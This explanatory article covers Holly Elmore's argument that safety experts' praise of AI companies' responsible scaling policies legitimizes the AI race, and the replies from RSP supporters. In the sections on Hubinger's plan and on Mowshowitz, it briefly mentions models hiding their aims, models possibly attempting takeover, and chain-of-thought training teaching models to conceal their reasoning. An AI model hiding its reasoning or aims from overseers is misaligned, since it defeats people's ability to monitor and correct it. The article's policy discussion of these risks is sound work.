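# Holly Elmore and PauseAI's argument that praising AI labs' safety policies legitimizes the race

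## PauseAI, Holly Elmore and the labs' safety policies

Holly Elmore is an American activist and the executive director of PauseAI US, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. Since 2023 she has argued that people who care about AI safety do harm when they praise the voluntary safety policies of the companies that train those systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. She says that approval from credible people makes continued development look acceptable to the public and to lawmakers. People who work with the companies reply that the policies are a practical first step towards the restrictions she wants. Elmore never published the argument as a single essay, and it is spread across her posts and interviews and the writing of her allies.

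Most of the policies in dispute are responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. Scaling means making models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power. An RSP is a company's published statement of which capabilities require which safeguards, and in early versions, companies said they would stop scaling if the safeguards were missing.

### From effective altruism to protest

Elmore earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard. From 2014 to 2020 she also organised there for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. She then studied wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In early 2024 she said in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that effective altruists had introduced her to the arguments about dangerous AI some ten years before she acted on them. The people she knew in the field hoped for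 a technical solution, a way to build AI whose aims would not conflict with human ones. Elmore recalls asking early on why nobody took the problem to the public. They told her that it sounded too strange, and that looking strange would hurt the community.

ChatGPT changed Elmore's estimate of the danger. She told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026) that if developers had reached fluent language simply by adding computing power, there was probably no major barrier to much stronger systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. YouGov polled American adults the following week and found that 58 to 61 percent supported a pause on AI research, depending on how it framed the question. Rethink Priorities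 repeated the poll and got 51 percent. The spread suggests that opinions on such a new subject were not yet firm, but even the lowest figure was a majority. Elmore concluded that the old reason for avoiding the public no longer held. She expected other effective altruists to agree, but few showed much enthusiasm, so she began to do the organising herself.

Elmore's first protest brought about 25 people to Meta's building in San Francisco to object to the company's open release of its language models. Her second was one of seven held around the world ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By 2026 she had moved from San Francisco to Washington, and PauseAI US had shifted from demonstrating at company offices to helping voters talk to their elected representatives. She had also left effective altruism because she had come to believe that any solution to the technical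 problem had to begin with government.

### One name, several organisations

PauseAI is older than Elmore's group. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, taking the name from the Future of Life Institute's letter, and staged its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The original group is now PauseAI Global. PauseAI's legal page lists the British and American groups as separate entities, with PauseAI UK becoming a company in December 2023 and PauseAI US registering in California a month later. PauseAI Global's charter (2026) describes a federation of local groups and chapters that share a mission and a message but keep considerable autonomy.

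People in PauseAI all want a pause, but they may not all share Elmore's view that praising the labs' safety policies legitimizes the race. In 2026, after attacks on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, PauseAI Global published *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. *Respectful dialogue* calls for citizens, politicians and industry to talk to one another, quotes an Anthropic statement about the lack of safety mechanisms across the industry, and counts Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among those who share PauseAI's concern. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, treats the pause as an instrument. He argues that a movement needs one clear demand, but that the constituency it builds could also support red lines, verification or an international AI agency.

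The groups have also used the companies' promises to put pressure on them. In June 2025 PauseAI led a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office over safety commitments that PauseAI said the company had broken. This is compatible with Elmore's position, because a campaigner can demand that a company keep a promise without praising the company for making it, but it does treat the promises as having some value. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the British group's work, is mostly about building political momentum for a global pause.

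In about September 2026, PauseAI Global withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. A volunteer posted the email announcing this to the forum LessWrong, under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The global leaders wrote that they endorse pointing out harmful actions and condemn attacks on people's character. This disagreement is about how to criticise individuals and doesn't show whether the global leaders think praising an RSP does harm, so Elmore's statements on that question are best read as her own.

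### What an RSP commits a company to

The idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) came from ARC Evals, now called METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an RSP specifies the level of capability that a developer is prepared to handle safely "with their current protective measures", and the conditions under which further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those measures improve. A good RSP would name the test results that signal danger and the protections a company then needs. It would also set out how the company will test in time, commit it to pausing if protections fall short, and let outsiders check that it has followed the policy.

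METR allowed an exception for a company that believed its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and that had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Such a company could keep scaling if it told its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic adopted the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 2 model might supply some information about bioweapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows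 early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Suppose Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2. Its staff test the model periodically during training, including what it could do after extra tuning costing up to 1 percent as much as the training. They find that it can now reliably guide a malicious user through work on a biological weapon. That puts it at level 3, where Anthropic must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) well enough that criminals or terrorists are unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. If that security is not in place, Anthropic has to stop training until it is. If the security is ready but expert testers can still extract dangerous help from the model, Anthropic may keep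 the model but may not release it. Anthropic also has to write the tests for level 4 before it continues training.

Anthropic called this commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a summary prompted by the British government's interest in such policies. It changed the commitment in February 2026, in a revision that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as the policy's most significant so far.

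### What Elmore means by a pause

Elmore uses "pause" to mean that every country should stop developing frontier models, with no end date, and start again only once it is safe. She described it to The Inside View as a stop to training runs that use significantly more resources than those behind existing systems, ideally under a treaty like the one against the spread of nuclear weapons. An RSP, by contrast, contains a conditional pause, which begins only if a stated condition is met, and Anthropic's RSP bound only Anthropic.

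Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic chose the thresholds with advice from ARC Evals and others, ran the tests, and judged whether its safeguards were good enough. Elmore wants governments to make these decisions, but no outside body could overrule Anthropic, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes itself as a voluntary framework.

She also wants companies to have to prove that their product is safe. In her view, everyone else currently has to prove that it is dangerous. Anthropic's first policy falls between the two. The company can keep scaling until a test finds a warning sign, so the burden of proof is initially on whoever is looking for danger. Past that threshold, the company has to show that its protections work. But Anthropic conceded in the same document that it was generally not possible at the time to produce affirmative evidence that a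 model was safe. That concession would have been enough to halt development under Elmore's rule, while under Anthropic's policy it mattered only for levels that no model had yet reached.

A company with a responsible scaling policy (RSP) keeps going unless someone finds evidence of danger, whereas Elmore's moratorium would stay in place until there was evidence of safety. She rejects waiting for the right moment to pause, which she compares to braking just before a cliff, because anyone who knew where the edge was would already have solved much of the problem. However, she does not say what evidence would show that it was safe to resume. When her interviewer asked what would happen if fifty years of research produced no assurance, she answered that people might then decide not to build the technology.

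The two ideas can overlap in extreme cases. METR wrote that some capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, might require protections far beyond anything available, and that an RSP might then commit a company to an indefinite pause. The company itself would still declare when it had reached that point.

### Inside game and outside game

Elmore explained her place in the field with two terms from her earlier work in animal advocacy: "inside game", which means working within the system one is trying to change, and "outside game", which means putting pressure on it from outside. She thought animal advocacy had a healthy mix of both. The Humane League negotiates welfare pledges with food companies and also holds protests. Activists from Direct Action Everywhere work further outside the system, and might break into a factory farm at night, take some animals and film the conditions.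 She reasoned that a meat company is more willing to sign a voluntary pledge when the alternative is worse.

People in AI safety had worked almost entirely from the inside, doing technical research, taking jobs at the labs and seeking quiet influence in government. In 2023 Elmore presented protest as the missing complement to that work. She said one benefit of campaigning for a pause was that AI companies might voluntarily adopt stronger safety measures for the sake of their image. One of her examples fits poorly with her later argument. She noted that the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrated when the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a clean-meat startup, while the Humane League was campaigning against Tyson. She used this to argue that radicals need not undermine moderates, but it also shows advocates praising a company without stopping others from attacking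 it.

She did see a difference between the two fields, in that few people outside AI safety could understand why anyone would help build a technology they thought might kill everyone. She was also already warning that a movement that depended on the companies for jobs and access could end up serving them. That warning came to dominate her argument, and by 2026 she was telling Shapira that nobody could be serious about safety and work at Anthropic.

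### The autumn of 2023

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, held a week of debate on pausing AI, and Elmore used it to argue for protest and public campaigning. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy (RSP) that month, and ARC Evals published a general account of RSPs a week later. Supporters of RSPs and supporters of a pause both feared an AI catastrophe, and they drew on the same small pool of readers, donors and volunteers, many of them effective altruists.

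In October Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, addressed the pause advocates on the forum. Hubinger welcomed their work in building public support but thought it lacked a coherent policy, and urged them to campaign for strong RSPs at every lab and then in law. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the design of RSPs, was more guarded, writing in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that policies like Anthropic's made a pause more likely if protections fell behind but were no substitute for regulation. Other safety researchers were unpersuaded. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, posted to the same forum, compared RSPs with ordinary risk management and predicted that the framework would do harm by default.

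The argument influenced the founding document. In the original wording, which survives in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, the group called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of a major catastrophe. On 26 October METR, then still called ARC Evals, revised the page to compare RSPs with "business as usual" and to say that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough. According to a footnote, it made the changes because readers had worried that people would think the group was recommending RSPs instead of regulation, or conditional pauses instead of an immediate one that could be achieved globally and reliably.

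## The argument that praise gives cover, premise by premise

Elmore has never set out her case against praising the labs step by step, so any numbered version of it is a reconstruction. Her statements from 2023 to 2026 support this one:

1. Voluntary safety policies let companies keep scaling by default.
2. Approval from safety experts is valuable to those companies.
3. That approval weakens the demand for outside control.
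4. The companies give too little in return.

It follows, on this view, that safety advocates should withhold their praise.

Elmore does not seem to have written a post about RSPs in 2023, when others on the forum were arguing about them. In her essay for that year's debate week, she mainly argued for public campaigning. She complained only briefly that the AI safety community was too friendly to the industry's own claims, such as that working with the companies to get access to their models was the best way to make AI safe. She applied this complaint to RSPs later, and most of the early criticism of the policies themselves came from others.

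### Scaling as the default

Under an RSP, a company keeps developing its models until a test shows danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented this as a merit in an interview, saying that such a plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary" (quoted in a comment on Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right*, 2023). Elmore objects to it. In a forum comment, she compared voluntary safety commitments to slave owners choosing to free their own slaves, and wrote that neither AI safety nor abolition should depend on "the whims of the guilty parties". She wants a rule that binds every company, just as abolitionists wanted to end slavery as an institution.

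Hubinger answered that an RSP could also produce a full stop if its thresholds were practically impossible to meet. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that a company pausing "until" it believes things are safe still faces the same competitive pressure not to pause, and to end any pause quickly. He wanted outside bodies to decide. His reply supports Elmore's premise about policies that companies write and judge for themselves, but it isn't an objection to a law that uses the same thresholds.

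Several critics thought the name "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) was part of the problem. Siméon Campos, who posted *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* as simeon_c, proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. He also wanted every RSP to open with a notice that the company had adopted it unilaterally, during a race, and could not show that it was sufficient. He wrote that "catastrophic scaling" might be a better description if a company could not rule out a 1 percent chance of extinction. Aguirre preferred "controlled scaling" or "safety-first scaling". Another commenter pointed out that a "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will continue.

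The British government used a similar phrase, "responsible capability scaling", before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Jack Stilgoe, in *Figuring on Biggering*, compared it to the factory owner in Dr. Seuss's *The Lorax*, who keeps "biggering" his business while insisting he means no harm. Stilgoe did not trust such policies to produce an honest assessment of the risk.

The name matters to Elmore's argument because anyone who praises a responsible scaling policy (RSP) has to repeat the company's description of its own scaling as responsible. However, Campos proposed using an accurate label instead, and an advocate who did so could praise a policy without endorsing the scaling.

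### What approval is worth to a lab

Hubinger wrote in his post that RSPs "could very much live or die right now based on public support". He was asking pause advocates for help, so he evidently thought public support was worth having. But he wanted it to spread RSPs to other labs and into law, while Elmore is more concerned with what approval does for a company's reputation among recruits, staff and the public.

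Her main example is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 and explained the move in a long essay. He wrote that he would help design the character and constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The constitution sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. He also gave his views on safety-minded people working at frontier labs. In a passage that Elmore reproduces in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*, he puts a significant probability on companies like Anthropic "destroying the entire future of the human species" with their technology.

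Elmore told Shapira that Carlsmith had listed every reason not to take the job at Anthropic and then taken it anyway, on the grounds that it could still do some good. She was especially angry that readers congratulated him, because in her view he had only admitted in detail to doing something wrong, and they treated the admission as a justification. She also thinks that hiring someone so well liked among effective altruists reassured Anthropic's employees about their own decision to work there.

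She offers no evidence from employees for that last point. The essay is also a poor example of safetywashing, or using the appearance of safety work to improve the image of a dangerous activity, because in it a new employee told the public that his employer's technology might end humanity. Elmore's complaint about the applause is stronger, because readers can admire a person's honesty so much that they stop asking whether the decision was right.

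Something like this happened to the journalist Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed Elmore for FOOM Magazine. He had sympathized somewhat with Carlsmith until he read her criticism, which made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. So public disapproval can change what a sympathetic observer thinks, though it is harder to say how much such observers matter to Anthropic.

### Does approval weaken the demand for regulation?

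The argument depends most on this premise, and Elmore describes two ways it could be true. One is that approval reassures people. She told Shapira that testing models can be worse than useless if nobody acts on the results, because it gives the impression that someone is dealing with the problem. The other is that being close to the companies changes advocates, who then ask for less.

In June 2025, Elmore wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (2022), her ongoing thread of short forum posts, about the fear she saw in effective altruists at the thought of opposing AI companies or losing "legitimacy" by not being associated with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, agreed and said he had struggled with this himself while he was there. He thought the companies had made racing seem cool, and that status and money influenced even people who believed they were immune. Esben Kran,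 a researcher who works with the labs when he thinks it improves safety, also agreed, and said the policy professionals he met were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause.

This testimony is useful, but it is about fear and ambition. People who want a career in policy might avoid the word "extinction" even if nobody had ever praised an RSP.

Holden Karnofsky, who supported RSPs, conceded in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that they could reduce the pressure for regulation. He wrote that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient and not regulate, or might write them into law when they could have done something more ambitious. Karnofsky, who disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president, thought the risk was fairly low and worth taking. He tried to reduce it by saying explicitly that RSPs alone were not enough.

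The best experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies can prevent stricter government regulation by adopting modest voluntary rules. Their experiments gave voters, environmental activists and government officials information about voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher rules. Malhotra explained for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that a company that does more than the law requires signals that it is already solving the problem, which makes burdensome regulation look unnecessary.

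In the published article, the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In an earlier working paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined.

That detail supports both sides of the argument about AI. When Hubinger wrote his post, only Anthropic had an RSP. He expected that governments would find it easy to act once 80 percent of companies had committed to safety standards and the other 20 percent were pressing ahead without them. The experiments fit that expectation, because a voluntary programme with prominent holdouts did much less to reduce demand for regulation. But Hubinger also wanted as many labs as possible to adopt RSPs, and the experiments suggest that people are most likely to accept voluntary measures in place of regulation when nearly every company takes part.

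The results apply only partly to Elmore's argument. Malhotra and colleagues showed that voluntary action by companies can reduce the demand for regulation, even among activists, which fits her worry about safety advocates. Her premise is about what outsiders say, so it also assumes that a safety expert's approval makes a policy more reassuring than the company's own announcement does. That is plausible, since people have more reason to trust a worried expert than a company praising itself. But an expert who calls a policy a decent start and says the law must go much further, as Karnofsky did, might increase support for regulation. People may also be less willing to accept voluntary measures against extinction than against pollution.

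In late 2023 some campaigners tried to deny RSPs official approval. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI was already arguing that voluntary commitments were inadequate. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a global cap on the computing power used in AI training and an international consortium to oversee advanced AI. Control AI says in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* that its efforts reversed a planned endorsement of scaling policies at the British summit, and that the prime minister refused to use the term when asked.

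If Control AI's account is right, campaigners can stop a government from endorsing an industry's preferred language. But governments still did not adopt the cap, so denying the companies approval may have kept stricter options open, but it wasn't enough to bring them about. Governments can also provide more cover than any forum post can. AlgoSoc's opinion piece *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was concerned with the legitimacy that world leaders had lent to the summit as a whole.

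Elmore's most recent evidence is the reaction to the US government's restrictions on Fable, an Anthropic model, in 2026. She had expected people in technical safety to celebrate a government finally stopping something, and was dismayed that many took Anthropic's side. She told Shapira that people who love using a model will find reasons to oppose a pause when one arrives. Shapira thought Fable was useful and nowhere near dangerous enough to destroy civilisation, so a person could want to halt the race to superintelligence and still consider this restriction a mistake. The reaction fits both explanations, but it would support Elmore's if the same people also opposed restrictions on models they didn't use.

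### What advocates get in return

In 2023 Elmore predicted that the AI safety community would keep helping the labs and that much of the influence it hoped for would never come. She reasoned that the companies did not need the community and had little reason beyond goodwill to do what it wanted. In a 2025 post titled "'Influence from within' on AI doesn't work, so bye bye", she called herself a hypocrite for telling people they couldn't change AI companies from the inside while she was still trying to change effective altruism that way.

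In 2026, Elmore told Shapira that Hubinger had argued to her for conditional commitments in 2023, and that Anthropic had since dropped its commitments twice. In her view, those commitments had been the reason to trust the company, so people who had vouched for Anthropic because of them should have reconsidered when the commitments changed.

This premise is in some tension with the claim that approval is valuable. If a company badly wants the approval of safety experts, those experts should be able to get something in return. Elmore partly accepts this. She suspects that Anthropic does some things to keep its employees satisfied. When Shapira suggested that potential recruits could band together and demand terms, such as the right to say publicly that somebody should stop the company, she said she wished people would do that.

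So her complaint may be that advocates give their approval too easily and don't withdraw it when a company changes its promises. That would justify praising a company only as long as it keeps its promise. To rule out praise altogether, she needs to show that advocates who have grown close to a company won't withdraw their approval when they should.

### Mowshowitz and regulatory capture

Elmore calls this failure regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. She gave Shapira the example of a bank regulator whose office is in the bank. All his friends work there, and eventually he sees himself as working with the bank's employees and forgets that he represents the government.

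Elmore informally described Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, as captured. He has no power over Anthropic, so the term can apply only in the looser sense that readers rely on his judgment. According to Shapira, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 70 percent. Elmore says his enthusiasm for Claude undermines that warning. She recalls asking him, after Anthropic had dropped the second version of its RSP, when he was going to write about it. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the US Department of War, and she says he answered, "When they have a minute to breathe." She thought he was showing the company the consideration one shows a friend.

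Mowshowitz published long criticism of the 2026 policy, so the exchange is evidence of at most a delay. A delay can still matter, because criticism damages a company most while people are paying attention. But when Shapira asked Elmore whether the newsletter was consistently positive about Anthropic and didn't criticise it, she agreed, and that claim is too strong.

Mowshowitz's record on RSPs goes back to 2023, when his *AI #35*, a round-up of the dispute, included a comment by Joe Collman. Collman argued that everyone with influence over policy should know that many experts considered a stop the ideal solution, and he feared that this would never become common knowledge if RSPs and their supporters left it out. Mowshowitz would have had little reason to include the comment if he had meant to give the companies cover.

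Later in the interview, Shapira pointed out that Mowshowitz criticises companies for training models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because this can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Elmore accepted that the concern was sincere and changed her objection. She now objected that Mowshowitz would keep using the model anyway, and that his example would teach his readers that they could worry about AI and enjoy it at the same time.

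### Praise, cooperation, use and employment

Elmore often doesn't distinguish between praising a lab, using its products, cooperating with it, and working for it, though each could affect the race differently. A customer provides revenue, an employee provides labour, and an outside evaluator may provide information that a regulator could use. Someone who praises an RSP provides only an opinion, which may influence other people. An argument against working at Anthropic therefore doesn't show that it is wrong to call one of its policies an improvement.

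Elmore is less absolute in practice than in her rhetoric. She told Shapira that she sometimes uses language models, though she limits this and never lets them write her words. Shapira uses Claude Code enthusiastically and owns AI stocks, and when he asked why she had not criticised him, she called the investments "playing with fire". She said his case was different because he doesn't cover new models in detail and his show isn't about promoting them, but she acknowledged that she might be biased in his favour. She seems most bothered when a respected safety voice makes the companies look attractive, which is also her concern about praise.

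Elmore has also allowed for some cooperation. "It should hurt to work with AI companies," she wrote in June 2025, adding that people should look for excuses not to, even if they saw an important reason to keep the relationship. By that standard, a reluctant evaluator who publicly criticises a lab could be acceptable, but she makes no such allowance for taking a job at Anthropic.

### Speeding the race and sharing the blame

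Elmore claims that praise speeds up the race or delays regulation, and that people who praise the labs are complicit in what the labs do. The first claim is causal and the second is moral, so they need different support.

Testing the causal claim would require knowing what the companies and governments would have done without the praise, which nobody has measured. The experiments on voluntary programmes make an effect on regulation credible but don't show how large it is. Elmore often blames the speed of the race on the companies' own arguments. Her February 2026 conversation with the writer Robert Wright, published by NonZero Newsletter (2026), has a chapter on how Amodei's "false dichotomies" accelerate the race. Safety experts may add to that speed by making such arguments respectable, but the companies also face pressure from investors and competitors.

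The moral claim became more prominent in 2025. Elmore wrote that the average effective altruist "actually is complicit in the safetywashing of OpenAI and Anthropic". But when a commenter elsewhere suggested that most effective altruists don't support what the labs are doing, she answered that she objected to the influential ones in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington. This narrower claim is easier to defend, since an ordinary effective altruist who has never endorsed a lab has contributed very little to its reputation.

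Vouching for a dangerous business can make a person complicit even if the business would have done just as well without the reference. Elmore relies on this idea when she attacks what she calls "the Anthropic defense", the claim that one had to take part because things would have gone worse otherwise. She told Shapira that people can make up whatever alternative history they need to excuse themselves.

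That warning is fair, but it also applies to her causal claim that the race would be slower if safety experts had not praised the labs, because that history never happened either. Her moral claim doesn't depend on the causal one, but she still has to explain why someone who says a policy is better than nothing, believes it, and adds that the policy is not enough is vouching for the company.

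## Replies from those who work with the labs

Evan Hubinger, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano made the main case for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023, although Karnofsky and Christiano thought a well-enforced global pause would be safer than RSPs alone. All three had ties to the companies or to the group that designed the policies. Those ties matter wherever an argument depends on trusting a company to keep its commitments, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

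### A pause with conditions

Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, complained mainly that pause advocates didn't say when a pause should end. He wrote that if they had a condition for resuming in mind, they should campaign to get it into RSPs, and that if they had none, they wanted a permanent stop, which he didn't think was realistic yet.

His plan depended on two kinds of test. A capabilities evaluation asks whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as copying itself onto other computers. A safety evaluation asks whether it would try. Hubinger thought that researchers could already do the first reliably, with careful engineering and some extra training to bring out a model's abilities. He admitted that nobody knew how to do the second. He then described one way things could go well, without predicting that they would:

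1. Labs promise to stop scaling when a model reaches certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet certain safety targets.
2. While models are weak, labs rely mostly on capabilities evaluations to establish that a model couldn't take over.
3. The policies admit that nobody yet knows what would prove a stronger model safe.
4. Governments use the labs' policies as the basis for binding regulation.
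5. Researchers learn to understand models well enough to rule out hidden aims.
6. Governments require that level of understanding for any model that might be able to take over.
7. Labs either meet the requirement or have to stop scaling, which pushes their resources into research on how models work.

Hubinger thought this was politically easier than an immediate pause because the strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. He also thought an early success would give safety advocates more influence, just as American presidents tend to gain support in Congress when they win votes there.

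The first steps work only if the tests catch dangerous capabilities in time. David Krueger, an AI researcher, objected that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, and that a model connected to other software can do things nobody would predict from testing it alone. Hubinger conceded that he had probably put his claim too strongly. But he thought such gains were usually small compared with gains from scaling, and said getting a model to reason step by step didn't help much on most tasks. That judgment now looks mistaken, because from late 2024 developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and performance improved greatly.

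Hubinger also suggested that a lab could keep its strongest model in-house, or share it only with partners whose setups it could test. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. In June it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards. Elmore told Shapira that if Anthropic believed its own warnings, it should have used the model only to strengthen computer security. A company can evidently hold back a product for a while, but Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

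Anthony Aguirre warned in 2023 that competition would pressure companies to end any self-imposed pause quickly. He posted the comment as aaguirre, an account whose profile describes a physics professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. That matches his biography in AI Frontiers, *Anthony Aguirre*, which gives his current position as the institute's executive director. The institute had published the open letter calling for a pause, so he was not a neutral party.

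Aguirre said that before resuming, companies would have to show an outside body that further scaling was safe, and he accepted that this might never be possible. He said the letter had asked for a pause because companies were racing to run ever larger experiments without reasonable assurances, not because any particular capability had appeared. He wrote that much of the work on standards that the institute had hoped for was under way, but that it was now "racing the un-paused technology".

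Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, was angry that Hubinger had called the demand for a pause unclear. He wrote that the labs should stop building bigger models and that people could work out later whether and how to restart. He was willing to accept an RSP whose thresholds were impossible to meet, but he thought the labs had already passed the point where they should stop.

Hubinger was right that the pause advocates had no test for safety, but he didn't have one either. He wanted RSPs to contain "an explicitly empty hole" where the safety evaluations for the most dangerous models would go. He and the pause advocates disagreed about whether labs should keep scaling until they needed those evaluations or stop until someone had developed them.

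### The risk of a partial pause

Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, worked at Open Philanthropy when he wrote about RSPs and has since joined Anthropic. Yet in 2023 he would have chosen a broader pause than Elmore was asking for. It would have halted work on better algorithms and production of the most useful AI chips, as well as larger training runs.

Karnofsky doubted that campaigning would produce anything like that. He feared a partial pause, in which some countries stopped and researchers moved to others, or a government banned large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving. When such a ban ended, companies could use all those improvements, and progress might be faster than if they had never stopped. A badly written law might also restrain only the companies that took the risks seriously.

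He didn't reject every incomplete measure. He thought an American law against training models larger than existing ones would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement, because other countries would take it as a sign that the danger was serious. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgment.

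He liked RSPs because people could support them without agreeing about the risk. Someone who thought dangerous AI was decades away could still agree that a company should stop if a test found a dangerous capability. Once people accepted that some conditions justified a pause, they could argue for stricter ones. He was also uncomfortable opposing an improvement just because people might mistake it for a solution.

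Some readers thought he had underestimated the public. One pointed to polls showing support for a pause, and argued that moral disapproval could slow the industry without the loopholes of a formal law. Another reader doubted that people would still support a pause that included hardware once it threatened jobs and the stock market.

Elmore had considered part of Karnofsky's objection in her 2023 essay. She accepted that if algorithms improved while computing power stayed limited, the next large training run could produce a sudden and dangerous jump in capabilities. She wrote that this could conceivably make a pause too risky, but she thought governments could manage the problem by controlling chip production or by raising the limit on computing power in planned steps. On balance, she expected a pause to allow more time for safety research.

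The restrictions on Fable in 2026 were closer to Karnofsky's bad case than to the pause Elmore had called for. They came through an executive order and dealt with access to an existing model. Elmore called this a strange way to regulate AI but welcomed it because she thought governments had to get used to stopping companies before the danger was obvious. So she will accept a flawed restriction as a first step if a government imposes it. Hubinger and Karnofsky defended RSPs in much the same way, although a company can withdraw its own policy but not a government order.

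Carl Shulman, another researcher, had a different reason to wait. In remarks that a commenter quoted to Elmore, he said a pause would do more good later, when AI was closer to being dangerous, and that an early voluntary one might use up the chance to pause later. He was more open to a binding agreement among the great powers. Elmore's essay gave three reasons for starting early: nobody knew how close to superintelligence development could safely go, nobody knew how long it would take to win support for a pause, and a pause that began just short of superintelligence would leave no margin if someone broke it.

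### Did RSPs make regulation easier?

Christiano had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. METR began there as a team that needed the labs' cooperation to test their models. He thought a very good RSP might cut the risk of catastrophe by a factor of ten. He also expected voluntary policies to make effective regulation more likely, because they would give lawmakers a working example and get people used to the idea that AI development needed serious precautions. He said he would have "significant reservations" about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder.

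Three American states have since passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California requires companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of their annual revenue. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

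None of these requirements sets a capability level at which a company must stop scaling. SB 53 comes closest, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a framework included a promise to pause, California could fine the company for breaking it. But the company writes the framework and can change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

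Christiano was therefore right that governments would build on the companies' policies, and the laws make those policies harder to ignore. But the laws fall well short of the fourth step in Hubinger's plan, because the companies still decide when to stop. Critics of RSPs had expected something like this, arguing that lawmakers who started from the companies' policies would end up with rules that suited the companies.

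It is harder to tell whether the states would have passed stricter laws if RSPs had never existed. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings. He did not argue that the companies' own policies were enough, so the veto is poor evidence that RSPs displaced stronger regulation.

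Elmore gives more weight to the companies' lobbying. She told Shapira that lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic had argued over how much harm a model would have to cause before its developer was liable. Both companies had published safety policies by then. A company that adopts a voluntary policy may still resist binding rules, and anyone who praises the policy as a step towards law should also look at what the company tells lawmakers.

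### Why would a lab improve its policy?

Another argument is that if safety advocates criticise every lab equally, a lab can't improve its reputation with them by improving its policies. Suppose one company pays for independent audits and its rival doesn't. If advocates simply call both reckless, the first has spent money without earning a better reputation than its rival. Christiano had a similar concern. He welcomed criticism that identified specific weaknesses in an RSP, but he didn't want people to forget that having one was significantly better than having none.

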